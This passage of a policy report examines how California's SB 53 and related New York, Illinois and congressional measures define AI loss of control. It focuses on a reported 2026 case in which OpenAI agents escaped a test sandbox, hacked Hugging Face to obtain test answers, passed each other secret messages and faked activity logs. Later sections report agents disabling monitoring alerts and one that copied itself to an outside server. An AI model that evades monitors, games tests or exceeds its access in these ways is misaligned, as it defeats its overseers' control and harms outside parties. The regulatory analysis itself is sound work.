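| Deceiving the developer | If it shows materially increased risk, outside tests designed to elicit it | Not listed | As in California | As in California |
| Circumventing oversight | Framework describes the developer's approach | Not listed | Framework describes its handling in detail | As in California, with yearly audits |
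| "Loss of control" in the findings | Yes | No findings | No | No findings |
| Usual reporting deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |

The Illinois audits partly address the complaint that nobody verifies compliance. An auditor must assess whether a company has substantially complied with the framework requirements, including the one on circumventing oversight. But the auditor doesn't have to decide whether the company's precautions are good enough, so a weak framework could still pass.

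Commentators agree that the California, New York and Illinois laws are closely aligned. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds their definitions of catastrophic risk "virtually identical", and Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, says the laws look like an "intentionally coordinated set". Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, consider the convergence more important than the remaining differences. *The new frontier*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls New York's change of course a case of the "Sacramento Effect". None of this shows that legislators outside California thought hard about loss of control in particular, because they adopted the control clauses as part of a whole set of definitions. Like California's law, the New York and Illinois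 laws don't define "loss of control" or "evading".

### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have been more willing to define the risk, though none of the bills and amendments below has become law. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss of control is. Stix and colleagues quote its definition, which includes any scenario in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", operates beyond its intended scope, pursues unintended goals or subverts shutdown mechanisms. The definition also covers a system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

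If the condition about harm to humanity applies only to the last item, the definition is very broad. It would cover the boat-racing program that went in circles collecting points, and a chatbot that wrote 300 words when asked for 200. If the word "otherwise" extends the condition to the whole list, the definition covers only grave cases. Courts would have to decide how broadly the Senate bill's definition applies, whereas under SB 53 they have to supply a definition themselves.

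In June 2026, Representative Valerie Foushee proposed an amendment on military AI, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It would require a Pentagon review of risks including "loss of control", such as systems that resist shutdown or evade oversight and that nobody can reliably contain. It treats a loss of control as catastrophic if normal technical means cannot reverse it, and sets no minimum number of casualties. Its computing threshold is 10^23 operations, a thousandth of California's.

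The amendment would also deny Defense Department funds to advanced systems that demonstrate the capability to resist shutdown, evade oversight or materially deceive their controllers without authorization, even if the attempt fails. This goes much further than SB 53, which does not forbid anyone to use a model. It may be unworkable, since a ban triggered by capability could exclude a model that had never misbehaved outside a test.

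Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced a bill the same month that does not use the phrase "loss of control" but covers much of what SB 53 leaves out. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give developers seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce about a model attempting to evade oversight, resist shutdown or otherwise undermine its operators' ability to control it, even if nobody was hurt. Developers would also have to report serious near misses that they escaped only by luck. Behavior in a test would be exempt only if the test alone elicited it, the model was not in production use and the behavior did not indicate how the model would act once deployed. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reports that Moran described the bill as an early-warning mechanism. The agent that copied itself to an outside server would almost certainly be reportable under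 the bill, provided the Secretary had designated the model as covered.

Other proposals deal with control less directly. The Office of Senator Chris Coons (2026) announced a bill with Senator Jack Reed that would require military operators to be able to deactivate AI-enabled systems, which guards against loss of control more than it describes it. The frontier provisions of the draft Great American AI Act closely track the three state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

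Congress could also override the state wording. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post on a July 2026 draft of the federal FRONTIER Act, notes that the sponsor's summary named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws the draft would override. It also warns that if a court struck down the draft's transparency duties, the override would survive, leaving no federal transparency rules to replace the state ones.

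## Did the wording cover the AI break-ins of 2026?

In July 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect, agents at OpenAI did almost exactly what the law's evasion clause describes, but California officials concluded that the company did not have to report it. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking real systems. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and got onto the open internet. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, they then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

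The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on 10 August, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation in late August. According to a summary by the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a secret message board and 700 of them joined the attack.

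Other companies' models also entered real systems during tests. The Assembly paper describes three such incidents at Anthropic, which later disclosed a fourth. Meta and Google confirmed incidents of their own.

### SB 53's tests applied to the hack

The agents' conduct matches two of the act's routes to catastrophic risk. They evaded their developer's control, and they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But nobody has reported harm close to 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage, so the hack does not meet the act's mass-harm threshold.

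The episode also fails the injury test, whichever definition of loss of control is used, because item (3) requires a death or bodily injury and neither has been reported. Most people would call the episode a loss of control, although the strictest definition might exclude it because Hugging Face stopped the attack.

Item (4) covers deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, and whether it applies is debatable. According to Mission Local's summary of METR's findings, the agents left each other secret messages inside OpenAI's systems and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception of the developer. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to improve their score, not to subvert monitoring, but faked logs make monitoring harder whatever the motive.

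The deception must also occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reports that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local describes reportable incidents in general as ones that happen outside an evaluation. Both describe a broader exception than the statute contains. The exception applies only to the deception clause, and "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, whereas OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. A court might still side with OpenAI, because a developer that removes a model's safeguards and asks it to defeat security controls has arguably invited some deception.

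The hardest condition to meet is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Hundreds of agents attacked a real company without anyone directing them, and similar skills used against a hospital network or a power grid could kill people. But these agents were trying to get information about a test. The Assembly paper also quotes a Politico report that most skilled hackers could have used the same techniques, although the models worked much faster.

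The act does not specify the baseline for measuring an increase in risk. If the baseline is what OpenAI already knew about its models, the company has an awkward defense, because the more dangerous it knew them to be, the less new risk the hack demonstrated. The clause probably did not require OpenAI to report, but this is much less clear than for the other two tests.

One of the models was unreleased, but that made no difference. Under the statutory text reproduced by CounselStack, the form for reporting an incident must cover whether it was "associated with internal use of a frontier model", so the act clearly allows for reports about models that the public can't use. The hack fell outside the wording mainly because it didn't cause enough harm.

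The July 2025 draft of SB 53, written before legislators narrowed its incident clauses, would probably have covered a break-in that compromised a company's servers. The break-in would presumably have counted as damage to property, which was enough under that draft. The draft also did not require deception to show increased catastrophic risk.

### What officials and OpenAI said

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. He spoke before METR published its findings on the secret messages and faked logs, so his statement does not settle whether the deception clause applied. A spokesperson for the office later told the news site that the act is not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity breach. That is true, but it doesn't explain why this incident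 fell outside the law.

Senator Wiener became more critical of SB 53 in public over the summer. In July he told KQED that he still considered the law strong but the work unfinished. In September he told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the hack because several things could trigger that bill. He is probably right, since its clause on unrequested autonomous behavior required neither deception nor injury. But OpenAI could still have disputed whether the hack demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

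The governor's office replied that Mission Local's questions ignored SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the act's yearly review does not have to cover the incident definitions. OpenAI did not respond to Mission Local. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had urged the 2024 veto, said they did not regret opposing the vetoed bill. Khanna argued that federal regulation would work better.

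The public doesn't know whether OpenAI filed a report with the Office of Emergency Services anyway. Snow's statement means only that the office did not think the law required one. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, which may have included the office. Companies submit their reports confidentially, and SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, but in anonymized and aggregated form.

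The same uncertainty extends to the rest of the act. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The public learned of the Hugging Face hack because the two companies chose to disclose it. SB 53's incident clauses would have allowed a company to keep quiet if its agents had broken into a less attentive victim.

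### The attorney general's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the hack under much older laws. The cover page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a Civil Code section on public nuisances. SB 53 does not appear on the cover page or in the complaint's opening paragraphs. It could still be relevant, because courts can treat a violation of another statute as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

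The nuisance claim is that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly building and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The deception claim concerns the company's assurances that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. He dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

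Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct, according to the Associated Press report *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He may have relied on the older laws because SB 53 provides only for civil penalties. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals.

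The complaint uses the phrase "loss of control" far more broadly than SB 53's reporting rules do. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Under item (3), OpenAI would have had to report only those cases, if any, in which someone was hurt. The figure suggests how many incidents the state could be missing, although nobody outside the company can tell how many were serious.

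A later episode may fit the deception clause better than the Hugging Face hack. According to Bonta, OpenAI reported in early October that it had found that agents it deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If this happened in ordinary work, the exception for evaluations would not apply. The state would still have to show that the agents had actually used deceptive techniques and that the episode demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

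Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the lawsuit alleges that the company answered subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A mandatory report under SB 53 would not have given him much more. Such a report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The state would have learned that there was something to investigate, but not how the agents got out or what OpenAI had known beforehand.

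SB 53 might still apply to the hack because it requires a company to follow its own published framework. A company can break that duty without anyone being hurt, depending on what it promised. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its "internal policies". If those policies are part of the framework, the failure could carry a civil penalty, even though the hack itself was not reportable. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made a similar accusation, claiming that OpenAI had broken its safety commitments by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, as Fortune (2026) reported.

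### Proposals to close the gap

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed before the law passed. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company wants developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for serious incidents. It would define these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face hack would easily fit that definition, which doesn't require an injury or a billion dollars in damage.

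The proposed definition also covers only harm to outsiders. The complaint describes a separate attack in which OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to the company's own critical systems. That would not qualify, and neither would the earlier example of an agent that copied itself to an outside server. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections against models circumventing internal controls, but a duty to protect systems does not require a company to tell the state when the protection fails.

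In November the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a long report on implementing the law. It describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. By that standard the incident clauses performed poorly in July, since the most important evidence of the year reached the state by other means. The report says California will need to ensure that "sufficient information on serious incidents is reported to the government", and it treats how the state sorts incident reports as an important choice. If California lowered the harm threshold, it would receive more warnings but would need people able to tell a dangerous escape from a trivial one. One member of the writing group, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports.

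Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26*, issued on 18 September 2026, refers to agents working "at times independently and at times collectively" to defeat companies' security protocols. According to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, the order told state agencies to draft new AI safety rules, including a version of the "kill switch" he had vetoed in 2024. The order also mentions a law he had signed earlier that month, which sets up a system for certifying independent organizations to review AI models for safety risks.

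The order's recommendations appeared on 18 November. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) lists expanded incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, verified containment measures and emergency state power to shut down dangerous models. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. These proposals go well beyond SB 53, which lets developers choose their own precautions, but they have no legal force until the Legislature acts. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January 2027, has promised to move quickly on legislation.

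| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it does or would do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's incident duties | In force since 1 January 2026 | Require reports of four kinds of critical safety incident |
| Law on independent verification organizations | Signed in September 2026 | Sets up certification for outside safety reviewers |
| Executive Order N-9-26 | Issued on 18 September 2026 | Directs state agencies to draft rules |
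| OpenAI's amendment to SB 53 | Proposed on 21 August 2026 | Would cover conduct that could breach a third party's security and confidential data |
| State recommendations | Published on 18 November 2026, not law | Would expand incident reporting and add testing and shutdown powers |

Wolffe (2026) reported on 2 December, in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, that Newsom also plans another executive order to help agencies put new AI rules into effect faster. The order would prepare the state for laws that the Legislature has not yet passed. Until it passes them, the same incident clauses would cover a repeat of the Hugging Face hack, and the developer would have to report it to the Office of Emergency Services only if the deception clause applied.
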